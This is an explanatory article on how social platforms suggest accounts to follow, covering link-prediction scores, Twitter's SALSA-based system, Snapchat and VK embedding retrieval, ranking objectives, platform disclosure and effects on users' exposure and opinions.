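# How social platforms suggest accounts to follow, and how this shapes what users see and think

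## Ties, feeds and account suggestions

Link recommendation is a social platform's suggestion that a user befriend or follow a particular account. Facebook calls these suggestions "People You May Know", Instagram calls them "Suggested for You", and X, formerly Twitter, calls them "Who to Follow". A user typically sees a few names and pictures with a button next to each, and pressing the button changes whose posts the user receives from then on. *WTF* (2013), a paper by Twitter engineers Gupta, Goel and colleagues, reports that Twitter's suggestions alone were responsible for millions of new connections a day. It is much harder to establish whether the suggestions also change what people think, because several other things have to happen after a user follows an account before the user's opinion changes.

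### Accounts and ties

Researchers use "social network" to mean a set of accounts joined by ties. On Facebook, the basic tie is a friendship, which is mutual because one person sends a request and the other accepts it. On X, it is a follow, which X's *Account Recommendations* describes as a subscription to someone's posts. A follow runs one way, so the other person does not have to follow back.

Because following someone requires nothing from them, people use it differently from friendship. Gupta and colleagues give the example of John, who follows Mary because she is an expert on software that interests him. They thought "interest graph" was a better name for Twitter's network than "social graph". Few of these ties were mutual in Twitter's early years. *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies* cites a 2010 estimate of 22.1% for reciprocity, which was lower than on other social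 networking sites.

One-way ties also allow follower counts (called in-degree in network papers) to be very unequal, because celebrities don't have to follow anyone back. In August 2012, according to Gupta and colleagues, active Twitter users had more than 20 billion follows among them. Over 1,000 users had more than a million followers each, and more than 25 had over ten million.

A network of five people introduces the other terms. Ana follows Ben and Chloe, Ben follows Dev and Eva, and Chloe follows Dev. Dev's follower count is two and Eva's is one. Ana follows neither of them, but people she follows do, which makes Dev and Eva friend-of-friend candidates for her. Two routes lead from Ana to Dev and one leads to Eva, so a system that counted routes would suggest Dev first. If Ana accepts, Dev's follower count rises to three. Anyone who follows Ana but not Dev then has a new route to Dev,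 which makes the system more likely to suggest Dev to them too.

When Ana follows Dev, she also closes a triangle, because Ben already linked the two of them. Two people who share a contact are more likely than others to form a tie, a tendency sociologists call triadic closure. The textbook chapter *Strong and Weak Ties* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) gives three reasons why this happens offline. The shared friend gives the two people chances to meet and some reason to trust each other. The friend may also want to bring them together, because it is a strain to have two friends who are not friends with each other.

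Closure, in which users follow accounts that their contacts already follow, can happen without an algorithm. *The Directed Closure Process in Hybrid Social-Information Networks* (2010) examined follows of Twitter accounts with between 10,000 and 50,000 followers. More of these follows came from users who already followed one of the account's followers than would have if the same follows had arrived in random order. Twitter's "Who to Follow" cannot explain this pattern because it launched some months after the paper appeared in March 2010. In *The invisible handshake*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) describe an experiment on X in which a single visible shared contact made users 35% more likely to follow a stranger back, so closure isn't only a result of people with common interests meeting each other. But this effect is well below what the triangles in existing networks would suggest, so closure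 must have other causes too.

One of those causes is homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed a century of research and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work and acquaintance. In one US national survey, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named someone of another race, less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would produce. McPherson and colleagues distinguish two sources of this similarity. Baseline homophily arises because members of a large group mostly meet one another, whatever they prefer, since there are more of them to meet. Inbreeding homophily is any similarity beyond that, and it includes the effects of schools, clubs and workplaces as well as personal taste.

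The distinction also applies to account suggestions, because a platform that chooses which strangers a user sees changes the pool from which the user picks. The platform can bring similar people together even without data on what they have in common. If Ana follows Ben because both are keen cyclists, and Ben follows Dev for the same reason, a system that uses only shared contacts will suggest Dev, another cyclist, to Ana.

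### What a feed does with a tie

Ties affect what a user reads only through the feed. A chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, the platform selects and orders the posts, and usually includes some from accounts the user does not follow. X offered both in 2023, as the "Following" and "For you" tabs. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on American users that made use of this choice. At the start, 76% of participants were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

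According to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, Facebook's feed system collects recent posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, and predicts how the user would respond to each. It combines these predictions into a score and sorts the posts by it. After sorting, it inserts "recommended content" from accounts the user has no connection to, and then advertisements. Users can switch to a chronological view to see the newest posts first, according to Meta's *User Control*.

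Ties determine all of a chronological feed and part of an algorithmic one. A user who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees posts from accounts they followed at the platform's suggestion.

A followed account's post does not necessarily reach the user. Perra and Rocha (2018), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation*, cite Facebook's figures from 2013, when an average visit could have brought up 1,500 stories and the system prioritised about 300. Studies that have no record of what users saw often use potential exposure instead, which means all posts by the accounts a user follows, whether or not the user saw them. Potential exposure is easier to measure than actual reading, and much larger.

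### Suggesting an account and suggesting a post

Platforms recommend posts as well as accounts, and people arguing about "the algorithm" often confuse the two. Content recommendation shows a user a single post without creating a tie. Link recommendation suggests an account to follow. If the user accepts, the network gains a tie, and the user joins the potential audience for every later post by that account. If Ana follows Dev, who posts three times a day, she could see about 1,100 more posts a year.

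Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) built a simulation around this difference in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*. Language models play 100 users who write posts and revise their opinions after reading one another's. In one condition, the program adds 200 mutual ties before the discussion begins and then keeps the network fixed. In another, it adds no ties but sends each post to four extra readers who have no tie to its author. The two conditions are designed to add roughly the same number of readers, since each mutual tie gives two users one more reader each, and 200 ties therefore add an average of four readers per user. The added ties give a user the same extra readers for every post, while the other method draws a new set of four each time.

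On a live platform, feeds and ties affect each other. A recommended post may lead the reader to follow its author. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed on X led users to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after switching the algorithm off. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) describes a loop in which recommendations shape what people see, what they see shapes the ties they form, and those ties change the network from which the recommender learns.

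### From a suggestion to an opinion

A link recommendation can change someone's mind only after several steps. The platform finds candidate accounts, ranks them and displays the top few. The user then accepts or ignores each suggestion. On X, accepting creates the tie at once, but on Facebook the other person must also agree, and Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* lists separate predictions for whether the user sends a request and whether the other person accepts it. Once the tie exists, the user must see a message from the new contact. This is uncertain enough that Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system* lists one prediction for a follow and another for a follow after which the user sees something from the account. Finally, the message must change the user's opinion.

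Something is lost at nearly every step. The invented numbers below illustrate this for one account that campaigns for cycle lanes, over a single round of suggestions.

| Step | Users remaining | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: the account is a possible suggestion | 100,000 | – |
| Ranking: it comes near the top of the list | 20,000 | 20% |
| Display: the user opens the app and sees it | 10,000 | 50% |
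| Acceptance: the user presses "follow" | 300 | 3% |
| Tie: the user still follows a month later | 240 | 80% |
| Message seen: the user sees a post on cycle lanes | 120 | 50% |
| Opinion: the user's view of cycle lanes shifts | 6 | 5% |

Suppose the platform then changes its ranking so that another 10,000 users see the suggestion. The number of follows will probably not double, because the system had rated these users as less likely to follow. If 1% of them do, the account gains 100 more follows instead of another 300, and if the rates at later steps stay the same, two more people change their view. No ordinary survey could detect that effect, even though the change in display was large and easy to measure.

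Counting every follow also overstates the suggestion's effect, because some of the original 300 would have found and followed the campaigner without it. If that is true of 100 of them, the suggestion caused 200 follows, and the count of 300 is 50% too high.

Small numbers at the end of the chain can still matter, since a platform suggests accounts to a great many users every day and ties can last for years. The final step can also work against the campaigner if his posts annoy more readers than they persuade. But evidence about one step is weak evidence about a later one, so it matters a good deal which steps a study observed and which it assumed. For instance, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues keep their comparison simple by having every simulated user accept every suggested tie and read every post. Under the same assumptions, and with no unfollowing, the 10,000 displays in the table would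 lead to 500 changed opinions instead of six.

### Three senses of "steer"

People who say that suggestions "steer" users may mean different things. In the mildest sense, the steering is a by-product. Gupta and colleagues present "Who to Follow" as a way to sustain and grow Twitter by helping users discover connections. Such a system may still favour accounts that are already popular, or surround people with others like themselves, without anyone wanting either result.

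A suggestion can also be a deliberate choice by the operator. Mastodon, an open-source social network whose servers have their own administrators, labels each suggestion with a reason. Its developer documentation lists one label for accounts followed by people the user follows, another for accounts with many active local followers, and a third, "featured", for accounts that the administrators picked by hand. Operators can also sell places among the suggestions. Twitter's *What are Promoted Accounts?* explained that "Who to Follow" included promoted accounts, which were labelled to set them apart from the other suggestions.

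Outsiders can also manipulate the process. They control neither the code nor the list, but they can arrange their accounts so that the system, or the user, responds to them. Shared contacts are an obvious tool. *Penetrating a Social Network* (2018), which studies how an outside agent can build up connections, cites work by Boshmaf and colleagues on Facebook in which triadic closure affected an agent's success in connecting with new users. In the experiment by Mosleh and colleagues, the accounts were bots made to look human, and the shared contact still worked for them. Meta says it discloses less about the signals it uses to detect problematic posts in the Facebook feed because of the risk of abuse by "bad actors".

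If accounts of one political leaning begin to gain followers faster than the rest, the cause may be a ranking formula that favours active accounts, an instruction from management, or a few thousand fake profiles following one another. Outside observers cannot tell which from follower counts alone.

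## How a platform finds accounts to suggest

A system that counts routes, as in the example of Ana and Dev, solves a simple case of link prediction. In link prediction, a program uses the current ties in a network to guess which new ones will form. It scores each pair of accounts that have no tie yet, then ranks the pairs. *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2004) put the problem in this form and compared several scoring methods. Twitter and the Russian social network VK later used some of the same methods to find accounts to suggest.

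### Five scores

The scores below use only the shape of the network. Γ(x) stands for the neighbours of account x, meaning all accounts that share a tie with it, and |Γ(x)| for the number of them. The simplest score counts common neighbours:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=|\Gamma(x)\cap\Gamma(y)|$$

Two people with eight shared contacts rank above two people with three. The drawback is that an account with thousands of ties shares contacts with a great many others, whether or not they have much to do with each other. Jaccard similarity corrects for this. It divides the number of common neighbours by the number of accounts that are neighbours of x, of y or of both:

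$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{|\Gamma(x)\cap\Gamma(y)|}{|\Gamma(x)\cup\Gamma(y)|}$$

This common measure of structural similarity is 1 if the two accounts have exactly the same neighbours and 0 if they share none.

Adamic-Adar takes its name from Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar, who used it to judge whether two personal home pages were related. It adds up the common neighbours, but those with many ties of their own count for less:

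$$\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_{z\in\Gamma(x)\cap\Gamma(y)}\frac{1}{\log|\Gamma(z)|}$$

A shared contact with few ties adds more to the score, because two people who both know such a person probably have more in common than two people who both know a celebrity. With natural logarithms, a shared contact with ten ties adds 0.43, and one with 10,000 ties adds 0.11.

All three scores are zero for any pair without a shared neighbour. The Katz score also covers more distant pairs, because it counts paths of every length ℓ:

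$$\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}\beta^{\ell}\cdot|\text{paths}_{\ell}(x,y)|$$

The constant β is small, so long paths add little. If β is 0.05, a path of two steps adds 0.0025 and a path of three steps adds 0.000125, one-twentieth as much.

Personalized PageRank scores accounts using a random walk that starts at x. At each step, the walker jumps back to x with a fixed probability α and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. The score of y is the share of time the walker spends at y in the long run. Without the jumps, the walker would drift into distant parts of the network, and the scores would depend less and less on x.

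### The same network, different suggestions

These scores can lead to different suggestions for the same user. In a new network, Ana follows Ben, Chi and Dev. Ben follows only Eli. Chi and Dev each follow ten accounts, both including Fay. Two paths lead from Ana to Fay and one leads to Eli, so a system that counts paths suggests Fay.

A random walk of two steps from Ana gives the opposite result, ranking Eli above Fay. The walk goes to Ben with probability 1/3, and Ben leads only to Eli, so it ends at Eli with probability 1/3. It can reach Fay through either Chi or Dev, each with probability 1/3 × 1/10, for a total of 1/15. The walk is therefore five times as likely to end at Eli as at Fay.

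The table also includes the other scores. The Jaccard and Adamic-Adar scores count every follow as a two-way tie and are based on the assumption that Eli and Fay have only the ties described.

| Score | Eli | Fay | Suggested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 1 | 2 | Fay |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.67 | Fay |
| Adamic-Adar | 1.44 | 0.83 | Eli |
| Katz (β = 0.05, along follows) | 0.0025 | 0.005 | Fay |
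| Two-step random walk | 0.33 | 0.07 | Eli |

If Fay gains a thousand followers who have nothing to do with Ana, her Jaccard score falls to 0.002 and Eli overtakes her on that score too, while the other rows stay the same. An engineer who picks a score therefore also chooses which of Eli and Fay ranks higher, perhaps without having thought about either kind of account.

Accuracy tests do not show which score is best. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg used the co-authorship networks of physicists in five fields from 1994 to 1996 to predict which active authors would start writing together in the next three years. Random guesses were right less than 0.5% of the time. Predictions based on common neighbours were right 18 to 47 times as often, and those based on Adamic-Adar 17 to 55 times as often, but no score was the most accurate in every field. Even the best set of predictions was only about 16%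 correct.

In condensed-matter physics, common neighbours and one version of personalized PageRank each made 69 correct predictions out of 1,150. But the two methods would have introduced mostly different people to each other, because only 305 of their predicted pairs were the same, and only 27 of their correct ones.

None of these scores depend on opinions, although a researcher can add them. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues simulate polarization using Jaccard similarity as a stand-in for "People You May Know", and compare it with a personalized PageRank in which the walker prefers like-minded neighbours. Opinions range from −1 to +1, and each tie's weight is 1 minus half the difference between the two accounts' opinions. From an account at 0.5, the walker is twice as likely to move to a neighbour at 0.5 as to one at −0.5. Results from the second method apply to a platform that takes opinions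 into account, directly or through something closely related to them.

### Predicting a tie and suggesting one

Link prediction, as Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg defined it, concerns ties that form on their own. A platform needs to know which suggestions people will accept, and the two can differ. *Who Should I Follow?* (Brzozowski and Romero, 2011) studied both on HP's internal social network, where employees could follow one another as on Twitter.

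Among 282,429 cases in which a third person linked two employees and one of the two did not yet follow the other, the missing follow appeared later in fewer than 3%. The rate depended heavily on the direction of the existing ties. It was 10.6% when both employees had mutual ties with the third person and 0.5% when the third person merely followed both of them, but a score that ignores direction treats these cases alike.

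Researchers then built a tool that suggested colleagues to follow. Over 24 days, 227 employees tried it, and 110 of them followed 774 people. Employees accepted 14.2% of suggestions made through someone who followed them and 9.8% of those made through someone they followed. Without prompting, the rates had been 0.8% and 5.8%, respectively. Employees accepted 8.7% of suggestions based on similar profile tags, such as hobbies and skills, compared with 11.6% of those based on the network.

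The users were volunteers at one company, some attracted by a gift card, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the reversal is a good reason not to assume that people will accept the same kinds of ties from a platform's suggestions as they form on their own.

### Twitter's system of 2013

Gupta and colleagues describe in detail how Twitter used random walks to choose accounts to suggest. The system they describe is no longer in use, and they were already building its replacement when they published the paper. Three engineers started work in spring 2010 and launched the service that summer. To save time, they held the entire follow network in the memory of a single server, with identical copies on others, and loaded a new snapshot each day. This left little room for other data, such as how long one user had followed another or how often they interacted, so the algorithms used only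 follows.

The server first found what the engineers called a user's "circle of trust". To do this, it ran a random walk like the one in personalized PageRank. The walk started at the user, moved along randomly chosen follows and returned to the start from time to time, while the server counted the visits to each account. The 500 or so accounts with the most visits made up the circle. Since the walk could run for several steps before returning, the circle could include accounts that the user did not follow.

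Next, the server built a two-sided graph with the circle on the left, all the accounts its members followed on the right, and a line for each follow.

Twitter then scored both sides of the graph with SALSA, an algorithm that other researchers had designed to rank web pages. SALSA also uses a random walk, but each move crosses the graph twice. From an account on the left, the walk goes to a random account which that user follows, then back to a random member of the circle who follows the second account. After several rounds, the right-hand accounts with the highest scores became suggestions. The left-hand accounts with the highest scores were similar to the person receiving the suggestions, and Twitter used these for its "similar to you" feature.

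The number of rounds can change the ranking. Suppose Ana's circle is Ben, Chi and Dev, and Ben now also follows one of Chi's other accounts, which connects the graph. If the three start with equal scores, the first crossing gives Eli 1/6 and Fay 1/15. But in a connected graph, the scores from a plain SALSA walk eventually become proportional to the number of circle members who follow each account, so Fay ends up with twice Eli's score. Similarly, friend-of-friend methods in general suggest accounts roughly in proportion to their follower counts.

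Gupta and colleagues were not certain why SALSA worked well. They suggested that it fits the problem because the problem is circular, since users follow the accounts that similar users follow, and users are similar if they follow the same accounts.

Evidence for this judgement of SALSA comes from an experiment that ran for several months on a small share of Twitter's traffic. It compared five methods: SALSA, personalized PageRank, a count of common neighbours, a search for accounts similar to those the user already followed, and a "closure" method. The closure method suggested an account only if it already followed the user and someone the user followed also followed it. The measure was the number of follows divided by the number of times users saw the suggestions.

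The engineers called this measure insufficient because it gives every follow the same value and because new users accept suggestions more readily than experienced ones. It also includes follows that would have happened without a suggestion. The standard version of "Who to Follow" blended the results of about 20 algorithms, so the winner of such a comparison was only one influence on what users saw.

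The planned replacement had two stages. Simple methods would produce a list of candidate accounts, and a machine-learned model would then score them, using retweets, mentions and profile data in addition to follows.

### Finding candidates by position

Snapchat and VK also work in two stages. *Lessons Learnt from Building Friend Recommendation Systems* (Yu, 2024) reports that Snapchat's first stage often gathers hundreds of thousands of candidates and cuts them to about ten thousand. A model that uses more computation then chooses around a hundred. An account that the first stage misses can't be chosen in the second, however well it would have scored.

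Snapchat used to find most candidates by listing friends of friends. *Embedding Based Retrieval in Friend Recommendation* (Shi, Chaurasiya and colleagues, 2023) identifies three problems with this method. Where few people use the app, a user may have hardly any friends of friends. Searching one step further is slow, because the system must look up the friends of every account two steps away. The list also doesn't show how strong each connection is. How much a two-step search misses depends on the network, but among the physicists studied by Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 71% to 83% of new collaborations were between people who had no co-author in common.

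Embeddings can avoid these problems. An embedding is a list of numbers that gives an account a position in a space with many dimensions. A program chooses the numbers so that people who are likely to become friends are close together. To find candidates for Ana, the system looks up her position and fetches the nearest accounts, which can be any number of steps from her in the network. *Heterogeneous Edge Embeddings for Friend Recommendation* (2019) describes an early system of this kind for the messaging app Hike.

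Snapchat calculates the positions with a graph neural network. Each account starts with numbers that describe its profile. In the first layer, the network averages the numbers of an account's friends and combines the average with the account's own numbers, using learned weights. The second layer repeats this with the first layer's results, so Ana's numbers reflect her friends and their friends as well as her own profile.

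The program learns the weights by comparing real friendships with random pairs. For a user, a friend and a randomly chosen stranger, it calculates a penalty:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \text{sim}(\text{user},\text{stranger})-\text{sim}(\text{user},\text{friend})+\Delta\bigr)$$

Here sim measures how close two positions are, and Δ is the amount by which the friend's similarity should exceed the stranger's. If Δ is 0.2 and the similarities are 0.7 for the friend and 0.6 for the stranger, the penalty is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such penalties across the whole network. Because the program learns from existing friendships, it also learns the homophily in them.

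To keep search fast at this scale, Shi and colleagues include only people who have used Snapchat in the last 90 days and divide accounts by region, so that each search covers only the user's part of the world. Most friendships form within these limits, but the search is unlikely to find a school friend who has moved to another continent. Ana will need a shared friend or some other route to find her.

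In a four-week experiment, Snapchat added embedding search to its existing methods for some users. Friendships made through suggestions rose by 5% to 10%, depending on the market. The top suggestions from embedding search overlapped very little with those from friends of friends. Users sent friend requests to both groups at similar rates and got similar responses.

*GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that embedding search had become Snapchat's largest source of friend candidates by 2025. Some of the largest later gains came from changes to the network that the program learned from. At first, a tie in this network meant a friendship. When the engineers kept only ties between users who had recently interacted, several measures, such as the number of new friends made, rose by between 5.8% and 10.8%. The engineers also brought back the friend-of-friend idea in a new form by searching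 from the positions of a user's friends instead of the user's own, which tended to produce too narrow a selection. This raised one measure by 10.2% and another by 13.9%. The company chose which launches to highlight, so these numbers give little indication of how often such changes fail.

*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) reports that VK still used the older Adamic-Adar score in 2026 to find candidates, alongside learned search and counts of user behaviour. The paper's graph neural network works in the second stage, on a network of 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. It is trained on suggestions that VK displayed, with acceptance as the right answer, so it avoids the gap found at HP between natural ties and accepted suggestions.

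Utushkin and colleagues also tested which information helps a model rank candidates. For each user, they measured how often the model ranked a candidate the user had accepted above one the user had ignored or hidden. Random ranking would do this 50% of the time.

| Model | Accepted candidate ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Number of friends the candidate has | 50.5% |
| Age, gender and number of friends only | 52.4% |
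| VK's previous graph neural network | 55.7% |
| New network without profile data | 60.0% |
| New network with profile data | 62.8% |

Most of the useful information was in the ties between users. The percentages are low partly because the test included only candidates left after an earlier stage had removed the implausible ones. In a two-week experiment, adding the new model's score raised friend additions from suggestions by 16%, which shows that a modest gain in sorting can create many ties.

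### New users and address books

All of these methods depend on ties, and a new user has few or none. If Ana has just joined and follows nobody, she has no common neighbours with anyone, and a random walk can't leave her account. If she follows only Ben, who follows only Eli, a two-step walk always leads to Eli, so her first follow affects her suggestions far more than her hundredth would.

Twitter's daily snapshots made this worse because they left out anyone who had joined that day. Gupta and colleagues moved new users to the front of the queue and wrote separate algorithms for them that used up-to-date follows. They considered the problem urgent because people who found nothing of value soon after joining were unlikely to return.

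Learned methods have a similar weakness. VK's model learns numbers for individual accounts during training, which takes 63 hours and is repeated periodically. For someone who joins between rounds, the model has little more than profile data, which on its own did barely better than chance in the test above. Established users' positions also go out of date between updates. In *Improving Embedding-Based Retrieval in Friend Recommendation with ANN Query Expansion*, Kung, Fan and colleagues (2024) describe frequent retraining at Snapchat as slow and costly, and add that the very uneven distribution of users makes it hard for the search to find all the good candidates. For accounts with few strong ties, Zhao and colleagues recommend using weaker ties as well.

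An online shop can show new customers popular products, but Yu reports that this approach does not work for suggesting friends, because a person's popularity doesn't mean the new user knows them. Snapchat instead relies on the new user's address book and the people connected to those contacts. The phone numbers form a second network, which exists before the user has any connections on the platform.

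Facebook combines address books with other data. In 2017, a Facebook spokesperson told Gizmodo that more than 100 signals went into the platform's friend suggestions and that no single signal was enough to trigger a suggestion. Facebook's help page at the time gave mutual friends as the most common reason, and also listed shared groups, tags in the same photo, schools, workplaces and uploaded contacts.

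Other people's uploads can affect a user's suggestions even if the user uploads nothing. One signal Meta lists for "People You May Know" is whether the suggested person has uploaded the user's contact details. Uploads also include details of people without an account. If Ben uploads his address book and Ana joins Facebook later, Meta can suggest her to him as a friend, and Ana's own first suggestions may depend on who uploaded her number before she joined. Meta also uses this data for suggestions on Instagram.

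This helps new users, but it can also expose relationships that people keep private. *Facebook and Discovering Your Sensitive Contacts in Two Easy Steps* (Weaver, 2016) warned that friend suggestions could be used to uncover sensitive information. For instance, if two patients have the same therapist's number in their address books, a system that looks for common contacts could suggest them to each other.

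Friend lists are private on Snapchat, but friend-of-friend suggestions can hint at who is friends with whom. Yu reports that Snapchat mixes candidates from its different sources using differential privacy, a technique that adds controlled randomness, so that users cannot easily work out someone else's friend list from their suggestions.

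## How suggestions are ranked and shown

A platform may find thousands of candidates for Ana, but it can show her only a few at a time. For *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), Duskin, Schafer and colleagues ran automated Twitter accounts in late 2022. The accounts followed everyone in the "Who to Follow" box on the home page, which typically held two or three names.

X selects which candidate accounts to show in three steps. It first samples candidates from each source, with the sample size depending on the source's past performance. It then pools the samples and filters out some accounts, using signals such as how the candidate posts and a "health label" that can mark adult content. Finally, a model ranks the remaining accounts by how likely the user is to follow them and engage positively with them. Because of the sampling, an account found only by a source that has performed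 poorly may never reach the ranking model.

The model also uses unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports, the time since the user signed up, and where on the site the suggestion will appear. The same candidates can therefore appear in a different order on a profile page than on the sign-up screen.

At VK, the score from the graph neural network is only one input to the final ranking. Utushkin and colleagues pass it to a second model, which combines many small decision trees. In the training data for both models, a suggestion counts as a failure even if the user did nothing and may not have noticed it.

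### What the ranking rewards

On Facebook, the chance of a friendship is the chance that the user sends a request multiplied by the chance that the other person accepts it. Suppose Ana is 20% likely to send a request to a local celebrity, who accepts 10% of requests. The chance of a friendship is 2%. She is only 5% likely to send one to a former classmate, but the classmate is 80% likely to accept it. That chance is 4%, so the classmate ranks higher.

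A platform may also care about what happens after a user follows a suggested account. Gupta and colleagues wanted suggestions to increase users' overall engagement with Twitter, so besides counting follows, they measured "engagement per impression", which was the amount of engagement with a suggested account during a fixed period after the follow, divided by the number of times Twitter had shown the suggestion. However, engineers had to wait for the period to end before they could judge an experiment.

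A ranking formula can include later activity too. In an invented example, the platform gives one point for a follow and w points for each interaction, such as a like or a reply, that it expects in the following month:

$$\text{expected value}=p(\text{follow})\times(1+w\times\text{expected interactions after a follow})$$

Ana has a 10% chance of following Gil, a well-known comedian, but she would never reply to him or like his posts, so that follow is worth 1. She has a 4% chance of following Hana, who posts about nearby cycle routes, and would interact with her four times. If w is 0.5, that follow is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

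| Ranking rule | Gil | Hana | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a follow | 0.10 | 0.04 | Gil |
| Expected value, w = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Hana |
| Expected value, w = 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.096 | Gil |
| Expected value, w = 0.5, Hana's chance of a follow estimated at 3.2% | 0.10 | 0.096 | Gil |

The order reverses when w falls below 0.375, because a follow of Hana is then worth less than 2.5. A prediction error can also reverse it. If the model estimates Hana's chance of a follow at 3.2% instead of 4%, Gil comes first even with the same weights.

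The choice matters more when the platform makes it for many users. Suppose 1,000 users similar to Ana each see one suggestion. Showing them Gil produces 100 follows and no later interactions, while showing them Hana produces 40 follows and 160 later interactions. An outsider who knows only that a platform values both follows and later interactions cannot tell which account it would show.

### What platforms disclose

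Most platforms disclose about as much as LinkedIn does about how it ranks "People You May Know". *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) describes LinkedIn ranking these suggestions by how likely members are predicted to connect and then interact, but omits the exact formula, which is proprietary. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) gives the same two aims and adds that LinkedIn combines several models to pursue them.

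Other platforms also use this combination. According to *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022), ranking scores in practice often use the probability of a connection, some measure of later engagement, or a mixture of the two. Researchers generally lack the data to train models that predict these, so they often use a fixed formula in their simulations, and their results may depend on a weighting that no platform uses.

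Meta's lists of predicted outcomes don't show how much each one counts. Snapchat's engineers have published more about how they train and test their models. *Sparsity-aware neural user behavior modeling in online interaction platforms* (2022) describes a ranking model that used 79 pieces of information about each user. It learned from friendships formed during one week and was tested on how well it predicted friend requests over the next four days. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snapchat judges a newly launched model partly by how many new friends users make and how many suggestions lead to a friendship in which both people send messages. A model that learns only from new friendships can still do well on the second measure, so readers can't tell from these measures what the ranking formula contains.

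Besides the 16% rise in friend additions from suggestions in the VK experiment, Utushkin and colleagues found an 11.5% rise in the number of users who added a suggested friend. Time spent in the content feed also rose by 0.28%, although the model ranked only friend suggestions, not the feed. The researchers attribute this increase to users having more connections and so receiving more posts. Two weeks is a short time for new friendships to affect a feed, so the eventual effect could be larger, or it could fade as the novelty wears off.

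Published results of this kind are only a selection, because platforms routinely run large experiments but typically do not disclose them, as Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments*.

Twitter went further in March 2023, when it released source code for both its feed and its account suggestions. *RETREIVAL SIGNALS*, a table in that release, shows that the account-suggestion service used follows both as information about the user and as the outcome its models learned to predict. According to X's description of the code, the service also supplied posts from suggested accounts to the "For you" feed. Users could therefore see an account's posts because the system had picked it for them to follow, even if they never followed it.

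But the release did not let outsiders reproduce anyone's suggestions, because key parameters and the trained models were missing, as Duskin and colleagues note. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that Twitter could not publish the models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside the company could run the system to find out why it had recommended a particular post to a particular person, and the same is true of recommended accounts. Narayanan considers data much more important than code. In his view, two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on different data.

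Twitter published the weights for ranking posts separately from the code because it adjusted them often. The weights set the relative importance of likes, replies and other responses to a post, so readers cannot use them to answer the question of Gil and Hana.

X published new code on January 20, 2026, and promised to do so again every four weeks. The release covered the "For you" feed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). An update described in xAI's *x algorithm* added "who to follow" account suggestions to the sources from which the program assembles the feed, but the notes give no formula for choosing or ordering them. The repository does contain numbers for posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cites a weight of 0.004 for each second that the system expects a user to spend on a post.

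### Where suggestions appear

X shows account suggestions during sign-up, in the home timeline and on profile pages, among other places. VK shows them in a sidebar, on a separate page and on an onboarding screen, and the same two-stage system supplies all three.

New users are especially receptive to suggestions, and Twitter's 2013 system usually had some ready before they finished the welcome steps. The best ranking for newcomers may differ from the best for other users. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a research review, cites a workplace network on which suggestions made new users more active and more likely to stay. The most effective ranking there put the most active colleagues ahead of those with the strongest connection to the user. This may be because a newcomer who follows only close colleagues could find nothing to read if those colleagues rarely post.

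An account's position in the list may also affect its chances of being chosen. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* examines whether a LinkedIn member would receive more invitations in second place than in third, all else equal. Comparing the invitation rates of the two places can't answer this, because the system puts better matches higher up. If members invite 8% of the people in second place and 6% of those in third, the difference could come from the position, the quality of the match or both. A model that learns from such data without correcting for position may overrate accounts because they used to appear near the top. Twitter's engineers recorded each suggestion's place in the list and where on the site it appeared, which is the information needed to examine this effect.

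A platform has to fill a box of suggestions on a page even when all the candidates are weak, but it can decide not to send a notification. According to *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, LinkedIn sends a job alert only if its predicted value is above a threshold. For recommendations sent as notifications, X uses one model to make a first selection and another to predict whether the user will open the notification and engage with it.

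Many suggestions come with a reason, such as a line naming people the user follows who already follow the account. Gupta and colleagues expected such cues to affect whether users accepted a suggestion, which is partly why they tested the whole service on live users and not just the algorithm on old data. *Beyond Personalization* cites research in which users were more comfortable sending an invitation when they saw evidence of a connection, such as documents the two people had worked on together. These cues can lead users to follow accounts they would not follow based on the name alone, as Mosleh and colleagues found with a visible shared contact.

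Users have some control over the suggestions they see. On X, they can mark suggestions as "not interested", and users in the European Union can see suggestions that are not personalized.

### Starter packs

Bluesky, a platform similar to X, also lets users compile suggestions for one another. In June 2024 it introduced starter packs, which are named lists of up to 150 accounts and three feeds, usually with a description. Anyone can create and share one. Newcomers can sign up through a pack, and any user can follow everyone on the list with a single button. Ana can therefore follow 150 accounts with one decision, including some she would have passed over in an ordinary box of suggestions, where she decides on each account separately.

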